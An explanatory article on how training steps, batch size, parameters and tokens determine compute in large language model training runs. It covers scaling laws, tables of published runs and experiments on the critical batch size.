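# Training steps and compute in large AI training runs: growth, limits and forecasts

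## What a training step is and how a compute budget is calculated

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeating one operation, the training step, many thousands of times. In each step, the training program shows the model some data, calculates how to change each parameter so that the model does slightly better on that data, and changes them all by a small amount. A run's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic it takes. Researchers commonly measure a run's size by its compute, partly because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and partly because outsiders can often work it out from a few facts about the model. The training compute of the most advanced language models (models that read and write text) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to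 *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI.

The compute used in a training run equals the number of steps multiplied by the compute per step.

### One step, in order

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A step begins when the training program draws a batch, a set of passages from the dataset. The batch size is the number of tokens in the batch. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) started training their model Chinchilla with a batch size of 1.5 million tokens and doubled it to 3 million midway.

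In the forward pass, the model reads the batch and, at every position, gives a probability to each token that could come next. The program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens was about 13.5%.

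The backward pass then runs through the model's layers in reverse and computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Finally, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, with the learning rate controlling the size of the adjustment. This update completes the step, and the program draws the next batch. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) also count steps as parameter updates in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

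An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. The standard run in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 250,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That makes 131 billion tokens from a training set of about 22 billion, or roughly six epochs. Large runs mix sources at different rates, so a single epoch count may not apply to every source. Chinchilla's training run of 1.4 trillion tokens went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 13% of its GitHub code.

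Developers usually fix the number of steps in a run, called the step budget, before it starts, because the learning rate schedule depends on it. Most runs gradually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the updates smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the actual run left the model clearly worse, because training stopped while the updates were still too large.

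Training has more than one stage, and each consists of steps. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict tokens in a large body of data, as above. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model produces answers or actions, each one receives a reward, and the update makes those with higher rewards more likely. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on examples, then trained with RL. Batch size in RL is usually measured in sampled answers instead of tokens, and generating those answers also takes compute. The formulas below are for pre-training.

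### From steps to FLOP

Compute is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for decimal fractions, the definition in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025). (FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip and a different quantity.) Two formulas lead from steps to FLOP:

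tokens = steps × batch size

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the batch size changes during the run, as Chinchilla's did, the total number of tokens is the sum of the tokens from each stage. The second formula holds for a dense transformer. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and "dense" means that the model uses every parameter to process every token.

The factor of 6 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each layer has to compute both the gradient for its own parameters and the error signal for the layer before it, and each of these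 takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Updating the parameters adds little compute because it happens once per batch, not once per token.

This formula is approximate, but it is close for the models that researchers have checked. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations of six models in detail, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 1% below the formula and 10% above it. The formula mainly omits attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), the report on a model for writing code, derives the missing term as 6 × context length × model width × number of layers, per token. This term is small for short passages but grows with the context. For a model with Chinchilla's width of 8,192, it would equal the rest of the computation at a context of about 98,000 tokens.

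In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how the institute fills its database, includes only the active experts in the parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. With the active count, the estimate for training on 14.8 trillion tokens is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in a table from Epoch AI. The total count would make the estimate 18 times too high.

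Suppose a hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters is trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 4 million tokens. It processes 400 billion tokens, and its training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹¹ = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The number of steps alone is a poor guide to compute. The first transformer, from 2017, trained for 300,000 steps, three times as many, but its batches held 25,000 tokens and the model was far smaller. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 34,000 times less than the hypothetical run.

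Doubling the number of steps, the batch size or the number of parameters doubles the hypothetical run's compute to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but the three resulting runs are quite different.

- **Twice the steps** takes about twice as long on the same chips. More chips do not remove the wait between one step and the next, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one left behind. The model gets twice as many updates and sees twice as much text.
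- **Twice the batch size** also doubles the text, but leaves the number of updates alone. Chips can split a batch among themselves, so a developer with twice the chips can finish in about the same time. The gradient becomes less noisy, since it averages over more text. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run*, part of a guide for practitioners, notes the reverse: smaller batches give noisier gradients and may need more steps to reach the same result. The gain fades beyond a point, the critical batch size.
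- **Twice the parameters** makes every step heavier and leaves the text and the number of updates as they were. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps. They also cost more each time anyone uses them.

### Dividing a budget between model and data

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict the loss from quantities such as model size, amount of text and compute. Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential estimate of how to balance model size against text, and it favoured larger models. In their fit, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large, with a batch 1.7 times as large and only 7% more steps.

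Hoffmann and colleagues, at the laboratory DeepMind, overturned this two years later. They trained over 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss L as a function of parameters N and tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model size, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training data. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but at a slowing rate. Minimising L with 6ND held fixed showed that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Four times the compute therefore means twice the parameters and twice the tokens, and twice the steps if the batch size is unchanged. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues arose because they had used one learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made short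 runs look worse than they needed to be.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This used about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

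The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart and fitted the formula again. They showed that the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the original paper's two other methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, and its best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the original rule.

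Applying the new fit (with its unrounded constants) to the invented run, and to two others with the same compute, gives the following.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Steps of 4 million tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 100,000 | 2.008 |
| 45 billion | 890 billion | 20 | 222,000 | 2.001 |
| 20 billion | 2 trillion | 100 | 500,000 | 2.009 |

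These figures are extrapolations, because the formula was fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters. The differences are still small. Missing the best ratio by a factor of five in either direction raises the loss by less than 0.01. By contrast, doubling the tokens of the first run would lower its loss to 1.981, and doubling its parameters would lower it to 1.993. The formula gives the same 1.981 whether the extra tokens come from more steps or larger batches, because it has no separate terms for steps and batch size.

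The table also shows why developers now train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. The first and last models are about equally good by this measure, but the last needs only a fifth as much compute to run. Using a model takes only forward passes, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so once the 100-billion-parameter model has processed 1.2 trillion tokens for its users, it has used as much compute serving them as it did in training. The Chinchilla rule leaves this compute out. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule is optimal only for minimising the training loss at a fixed training budget. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) included the compute for use and found that heavy demand shifts the optimum towards smaller models trained for longer. In its experiments quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though at extreme ratios the Chinchilla fitting method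 overstated the gain from more data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for models that make several attempts at each question, using training runs about 9,000 times smaller than the invented one.

Developers have since trained models on more tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on over 15 trillion tokens, which *Scaling laws* calculates as 1,875 per parameter, or 94 times the rule of 20. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some of that growth probably reflects the move to mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter, and it is unclear which figure to compare with 20 because the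 rule came from dense models.

### Disclosed, estimated and projected figures

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs come from different sources. Some developers disclose them. Meta reported that its flagship Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The accuracy of such a figure depends almost entirely on whether the developer reported the inputs correctly.

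When a model's maker publishes less, outsiders estimate the training compute. They may multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. Epoch AI gives the estimates in its database 90% confidence ranges of a factor of 3 either way for those it labels "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is labeled "Speculative" because it rests on secondhand reporting. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes about two years to increase by a factor of 31.

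Even a careful team's projections for runs that nobody has carried out can be far off. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best number of training tokens for a model with 10 trillion parameters. One method gave 216 trillion tokens, while the faulty fit, based on largely the same runs, gave 1,426 trillion.

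## Step counts and compute in developers' own reports

Few developers report the number of steps in a training run. More report the training tokens, batch size and parameter count, which readers can use to calculate the step count and compute. They can then compare several runs to see whether compute grew because developers ran more steps or because each step became larger.

Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, collected the batch sizes of well-known models from their developers' papers, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training FLOP of the older ones. The other entries below rest mainly on the developers' own accounts: Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V4*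 (2026), the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) from a Japanese project, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six models and releases their training logs. (K2-Horizon and Kimi K2 are unrelated.)

The table covers pre-training only. Values in italics are calculated, and the rest are stated in the reports. The sign ≥ marks a step count calculated from the final batch size, because that count is too low if the run began with smaller batches. For mixture-of-experts models, the figure in brackets is the number of active parameters. A dash marks a missing value.

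| Run | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Batch (million tokens) | Steps | FLOP | Chips and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 2018 | 0.34 | *0.13* | 0.13 | 1,000,000 | *2.7 × 10²⁰* | 64 TPUs, 4 days |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 | 0.3 | 3.2 | *≥ 94,000* | 3.1 × 10²³ | – |
| Gopher, 2021 | 280 | 0.3 | 3, then 6 | *75,000* | *5.0 × 10²³* | – |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | 1.5, then 3 | *700,000* | *5.9 × 10²³* | – |
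| PaLM, 2022 | 540 | *0.78* | 1, 2, then 4 | 255,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | – |
| GLM-130B, 2022 | 130 | 0.4 | 8.7 | *≥ 46,000* | *3.1 × 10²³* | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 4, 8, then 16 | *1,100,000* | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Up to 16,384 H100s, *at least 67 days* |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 671 (37) | 14.8 | 63 | *≥ 235,000* | *3.3 × 10²⁴* | 2,048 H800s, *54 days* |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 1,000 (32) | 15.5 | 67 | *231,000* | *3.0 × 10²⁴* | – |
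| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 | 284 (13) | 32 | 75.5 | *≥ 424,000* | *2.5 × 10²⁴* | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1,600 (49) | 33 | 94.4 | *≥ 350,000* | *9.7 × 10²⁴* | – |
| K2-Horizon 375B, 2026 | 375 (23) | 15.1 | 33.6 | 450,000 | *2.1 × 10²⁴* | – |
| K2-Horizon 32B, 2026 | 32 | 21.9 | 19.9 | 1,100,000 | *4.2 × 10²⁴* | – |
| LLM-jp-4 8B, 2026 | 8 | 10.5 | *2.1, then 8.4* | 3,500,000 | *5.0 × 10²³* | – |

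The growth in batch size can be measured in copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts at roughly 125,000 tokens. One batch for BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in missing words, held the equivalent of about one copy. A GPT-3 batch held about 26 copies, and a DeepSeek-V4-Pro batch holds about 755.

BERT's figures may be too high. They assume that every batch held 256 passages of 512 tokens each, or 0.13 million tokens, which gives 131 billion tokens and about 40 epochs for the whole run. But BERT's developers used passages of only 128 tokens for 90% of the steps. If each batch still held 256 passages, the run processed about 43 billion tokens, made about 13 epochs, and used a third of the compute shown in the table.

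DeepSeek reports that pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips. That is 54 days, which fits its statement that pre-training took less than two months. Dividing the estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by those chip-hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Meta got 380 to 430 trillion from each of its H100s, a closely related chip, so the compute estimate is plausible.

### Llama 3.1 405B, from batch schedule to total compute

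Meta began training this model with a batch of 4 million tokens, because smaller batches made early training more stable. To use the hardware more efficiently, it doubled the batch to 8 million after training on 252 million tokens, and again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. These batch sizes are rounded. Meta reports that 128 groups of chips each handled 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, so the largest batch was 16,777,216 tokens, or 2²⁴. The smaller batches were presumably 2²² and 2²³ tokens.

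The model is dense, so each step costs 6 × 405 billion × the batch size.

| Batch (tokens) | Tokens processed | Steps | FLOP per step | FLOP in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,194,304 | 252 million | 60 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 8,388,608 | 2.87 trillion | 342,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 16,777,216 | 12.73 trillion | 759,000 | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.09 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 15.6 trillion | 1,101,000 | | 3.79 × 10²⁵ |

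The total agrees with the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta published, but Meta probably used the same formula, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Including attention at a context of 8,192 tokens would raise the total by about 4%, to around 3.95 × 10²⁵.

The step count is less certain than the compute. A first stage of 60 steps is hard to believe, because the learning rate took 8,000 steps to warm up. I suspect Meta wrote "252M" tokens where it meant "252B", which would make the first stage about 60,000 steps of 4,194,304 tokens each.

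Meta's account of the end of training is similarly odd. It reports lowering the learning rate to zero over the final 40 million tokens, or between two and three steps, while its tests of the same technique on a smaller model used 40 billion tokens. Li and colleagues included both figures unchanged in their compilation.

If the first stage did last 252 billion tokens, the total rises to 1.13 million steps. Meta also trained on about 800 billion tokens of long passages near the end, and it is unclear from its description whether the 15.6 trillion includes them. If it doesn't, they add about 48,000 steps. The possible totals range from 1.10 to 1.18 million steps, all a little below the 1.2 million over which Meta planned to lower the learning rate. The gap is far smaller than the 25% at which Hoffmann and colleagues saw clear harm. These different readings change the compute by at most about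 5%.

Meta does not say how long the whole run took. It measured 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 16,384 chips. At that speed, a step with the largest batch would take about 6.2 seconds, and the full 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days. The real run must have lasted longer, since Meta used fewer chips for part of it and lost some time to interruptions. The 54 days in its report cover only a sample period.

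### More steps or larger steps

Between BERT and Llama 3.1 405B, training compute rose about 140,000-fold, while the number of steps rose by about 10%. Nearly all of the growth came from using more compute per step. Llama had about 1,200 times as many parameters as BERT, and its average batch held about 108 times as many tokens.

Eight of the fourteen runs in the table took between 100,000 and 1 million steps, and several others were close to that range. GLM-130B, a Chinese model, took fewer than 50,000 steps, and the smaller LLM-jp-4 model took 3.5 million, the most in the table. Step counts still vary much less than compute, and the two are only weakly related. The LLM-jp-4 run used 75 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, despite taking more steps.

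The choice of BERT as a starting point also matters a lot. The next table splits the growth in compute between pairs of runs into the three factors that multiply to give it.

| From | To | Compute | Steps | Tokens per step | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | GPT-3 | × 1,180 | × 0.09 | × 24 | × 515 |
| GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | × 120 | × 12 | × 4.4 | × 2.3 |
| GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | × 10 | × 2.5 | × 20 | × 0.21 |
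| GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | × 31 | × 3.7 | × 30 | × 0.28 |

Most of the growth in training compute from 2018 to 2024 came from more compute per step. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for about a tenth as many steps as BERT, so the step count fell sharply before it rose again. From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, steps grew about 12-fold and compute per step about 10-fold, so the two contributed almost equally. For the two DeepSeek models, compute per step contributed somewhat more than the number of steps. Since 2020, additional steps have contributed between a third and a half of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

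Up to GPT-3, compute per step grew mostly because models had more parameters. The sparse models that followed used far fewer active parameters than GPT-3's 175 billion, but their larger batches more than made up for the difference. Step counts stayed moderate because batches grew along with datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, trained on 110 times as many tokens as GPT-3, in batches 30 times as large. Experiments on the critical batch size explain why developers could enlarge batches this much without wasting most of the extra data.

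Comparisons between models from the same developer show how much the step count depends on the developer's choices. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used similar compute, but Chinchilla took about nine times as many steps. It had a quarter of the parameters and half the batch size, so each step used an eighth of the compute. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a dense model and a sparse model trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. The dense model took 3.5 million steps and the sparse one took 2 million, only because the dense model's batches were half as large during the first 6.3 trillion tokens.

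The K2-Horizon team first planned a batch size of 67 million tokens for its largest model, close to DeepSeek-V3's, because the two runs had similar token budgets. The team halved the batch size after small-scale tests. Training then took 450,000 steps instead of the planned 225,000, with the same text and compute.

Four models from the same project, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, each trained for 1.1 million steps with identical batch sizes, but their compute ranged from about 5 × 10²³ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This 8.5-fold difference comes entirely from the number of active parameters. The 32-billion-parameter dense model used about twice as much compute as the 375-billion-parameter flagship, which activates only 23 billion parameters per token and trained on less text.

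### Ramps, sparse models and missing developers

Dividing a run's tokens by its final batch size always undercounts the steps if the batch grew during training. For Llama 3.1 405B, this method gives 930,000 steps, about 16% too few. GPT-3's batch rose linearly from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens; OpenAI gave that range for a family of models, without a separate value for the largest. If the batch grew in proportion to the tokens already processed, this increase added between 5,000 and 14,000 steps to the 94,000 in the table. Because early batches are small, a growth period that covers at most 4% of the text can account for over a tenth of the steps. DeepSeek-V4's batches also started small, but it is not known how long they took to reach full size, so its counts could be further off.

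Batch-size ramps hardly affect compute, which depends on the total number of tokens, but they do affect any claim about how many updates a model received. A simple average also hides that the updates used batches of different sizes. In Llama's case, the stage with the largest batches accounted for 69% of the steps and 82% of the compute.

A DeepSeek-V4-Pro step processes more than five times as many tokens as the largest Llama 3.1 405B step but takes about a third less compute (2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against 4.1 × 10¹⁹), because the model is sparse and uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. The estimates for DeepSeek-V4 are rougher than those for dense models because its attention layers, which the formula omits, differ from the standard design.

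The amount of text in a token also varies between tokenizers. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so the same number of tokens covers about 24% more text. This difference is small next to a 30-fold growth in batch size, but it matters when two runs differ by only a few tens of per cent.

A published step count can also leave out work that the chips did. When training becomes unstable and the loss jumps, developers usually return to a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and train again from there, discarding the steps taken since it was saved. *K2-Horizon* records this in unusual detail. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and 40 times during the flagship's pre-training it went back further than the latest one, by up to 4,217 steps. Near step 200,500, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more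 than 40 times before engineers returned to an earlier one. The 450,000 steps in the table include only those that led to the final model.

By the team's figures, if each of these longer returns had gone back as far as the deepest one in its phase of training, together they would have discarded 164,000 steps, or 36% of the published count. The true number must be lower, though the many shorter restarts also discarded some steps. DeepSeek, by contrast, reports that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint while training DeepSeek-V3, and Meta saw few jumps in the loss. The K2-Horizon record therefore does not justify adding a standard allowance for discarded steps to every run.

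Developers also differ on where pre-training ends. After the 450,000 steps, the K2-Horizon team trained its flagship model for another 57,000 on about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected data and longer passages, a stage it calls mid-training. Including these steps would raise the count by 13%. For DeepSeek-V3, the comparable stage of training on longer passages took only 119,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the total.

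The largest problem is that many runs are missing. This arithmetic requires a developer to publish the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the batch size, and even open developers often omit one of them. *GLM-5* (2026), which covers a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, describes a gradual increase in batch size but refers to the settings of the previous model, GLM-4.5, for details. Li and colleagues found no batch sizes for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, although Alibaba discloses using more than 35 trillion training tokens.

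Closed developers publish even less, and the table has no recent model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Its 2026 runs are much smaller than the largest runs one would expect by now. The largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used about a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out two years earlier. If compute had grown fivefold a year from Llama 3.1 405B, a run in mid-2026 would use nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The open runs cannot show how a closed developer would divide that compute between the number of steps and the size of each step. If it kept to a million steps, each would need about 10²¹ FLOP, about 25 times as much as Llama's largest step.

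## Experiments on trading more steps for larger batches

Chips can split the work within a training step, but the steps must run in order because each one needs the parameters from the one before. In data parallelism, the usual arrangement, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes the gradient on its own part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, and each makes the update that a single chip would have made from the whole batch.

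A developer with more chips can therefore process the same text sooner by making fewer updates with larger batches. Whether the model ends up as good depends on how much the larger batch improves each update, which depends on the noise in the gradient.

### Gradient noise

The ideal gradient would be an average over all possible training text. Each step estimates it from one batch, much as a pollster estimates public opinion from a sample. Different texts, such as a recipe and a legal contract, push the parameters in different directions, and the mix in any batch is partly chance. The resulting error in the estimate is called gradient noise. Its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the noise.

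McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how this affects progress. They approximated the loss around the current parameters by a quadratic curve and found the best size of update for a noisy gradient. With a batch of size B, the expected fall in loss from one step is then

fall in loss = largest possible fall / (1 + noise scale / B)

The noise scale measures how much the gradients of single examples differ. In its simple form, it is the variance of those gradients, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. With a batch one tenth the size of the noise scale, a training step achieves 9% of the largest possible fall in loss. Doubling the batch raises this to 17%, so the extra data is nearly all useful. With a batch ten times the noise scale, a step achieves 91%, and doubling the batch adds only 4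 percentage points.

The noise scale should also grow during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the amount the gradient varies between examples stays about the same.

### The trade-off formula

That argument covers a single step. Averaging it over a whole run gave McCandlish and colleagues a relation between the number of steps S and the number of training examples E that a model needs to reach a chosen level of performance:

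(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

Smin is the number of steps needed with an extremely large batch, and Emin is the amount of data needed with a very small one. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. Since E equals S times the batch size B, the relation splits into two simpler ones:

S = Smin × (1 + critical batch size / B)

E = Emin × (1 + B / critical batch size)

Suppose reaching some loss takes at least 50,000 steps and at least 100 billion tokens. The critical batch size is then 2 million tokens. For a fixed model, compute is proportional to the number of tokens processed.

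| Batch (million tokens) | Steps | Tokens (billion) | Compute relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 125 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 8 | 62,500 | 500 | 5 |
| 32 | 53,125 | 1,700 | 17 |

Raising the batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens cuts the number of steps by 60% and increases compute by 60%. Raising it from 2 million to 8 million cuts the remaining steps by 37.5% but multiplies compute by 2.5. The tradeoff changes gradually, and the critical batch size is the point where the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. A developer who cares more about cost than speed would stay well below it.

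McCandlish and his co-authors tested the formula on eight tasks, including image recognition and video games. On most of them, they trained at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and recorded the steps and data needed. The formula mostly fitted the results well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images, for a small model that compresses pictures, to over 10 million observations, for agents playing Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound because the full set of runs was too expensive. The noise scale predicted these values to within about a factor of ten. Their only language model was a single-layer LSTM, a design that predates the transformer.

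Larger batches also stop helping beyond a certain size when developers train language models with RL. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), runs with different batch sizes improved at about the same rate per sampled answer up to a certain batch size, but runs with larger batches did not match that rate.

### Separating data from model size

Kaplan and colleagues used the formula in 2020 to fit the critical batch size of transformers as a function of the loss alone. On this view, a larger model can use a larger batch because it reaches a lower loss. But larger models are usually trained on more text too, so either the model's size or the extra text could explain the larger batch.

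Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, varied model size and the amount of training data separately. They trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the steps that each batch size needed to reach a target loss. The target was the loss that the same model reached with small batches of 256 passages (131,000 tokens). A normal learning-rate schedule requires choosing the number of steps in advance, but the experiment was measuring that number, so they kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters.

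They also defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more data than the small-batch run. The 2018 definition allows 100% more. In the worked example above, the stricter definition gives a critical batch size of 400,000 tokens instead of 2 million. Figures from the two definitions can therefore differ about fivefold even when the underlying results agree.

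When model size and data grew together at the Chinchilla ratio, the critical batch size rose as model size to the power 0.47. The fit gives about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest. When the team held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the training text from 0.28 to 4 times the Chinchilla amount, the exponent was again 0.47, so quadrupling the data raised the critical batch size 1.9-fold. When they instead fixed the data at 3.07 billion tokens and varied model size, the exponent dropped to 0.087, so quadrupling the parameters raised the critical batch size by only 13%. Widening a model's layers had the same effect on the critical batch size as adding more layers.

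(Anyone reusing the data formula should check the units. The paper gives the token count in billions, but its fits agree with one another only if the count is in millions.)

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Cerebras, found nearly the same exponent with a different method. The team trained models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters with ordinary learning-rate schedules. For each batch size, they trained on several amounts of text and fitted a curve of loss against tokens. They used these curves to estimate how many tokens each batch size would need to reach a given loss, then fitted the 2018 formula to the estimates. The critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.46 in the smaller runs and about 0.5 with the larger runs included.

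A small and a large model trained on the same text have nearly the same critical batch size, even though the large one reaches a lower loss. Two teams found this with different data, schedules and definitions, which makes it the best-supported result in this literature. It contradicts the idea that loss alone sets the critical batch size.

### The best batch for a fixed amount of text

In practice, the smallest possible batch does not always use data most efficiently, although the 2018 formula implies that it does. Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras trained a model with 610 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter at eight batch sizes. The loss was lowest, at 2.563, with 252 passages per batch. It was slightly worse with 63 passages (2.579) and much worse with 8,064 (2.891). The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and amount of text. *How to Set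 the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes it from the critical batch size. The Cerebras team found that the optimal batch size grows more slowly than the critical one, as about the 0.4 power of the amount of data.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, handled both quantities with one formula. He replaced the data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula with separate terms for batch size M and number of steps K:

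L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here N is the number of parameters and E is again the irreducible loss. For a fixed number of tokens, a larger M means a smaller K, so the loss is lowest at an intermediate batch size. Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and steps from another team's published runs. The fit gives an optimal batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 for D tokens, which rises more steeply than in *Power Lines*. Any batch size within a range of about fourfold wastes no more than 5% of the compute.

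His formula also reproduces the finding that critical batch size tracks the amount of data and barely depends on model size. This supports the finding less than a third experiment would, because the formula assumes that model size doesn't affect the batch and step terms. Schaipp acknowledges that the formula's irreducible loss is about zero on these runs, which cannot be right for human text, and that its predicted losses drift from the measured ones for the largest and smallest amounts of data.

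### Batch-size warm-up

If the critical batch size grows during a run, a batch size that is wasteful at the start may not be later. Language model developers routinely start with small batches and enlarge them during training, a practice called batch-size warm-up. Meta did this with Llama 3.1 405B. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) points out that batch-size warm-up has received far less theoretical attention than learning-rate schedules.

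In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly measured the growth of the critical batch size in OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took checkpoints from different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models.

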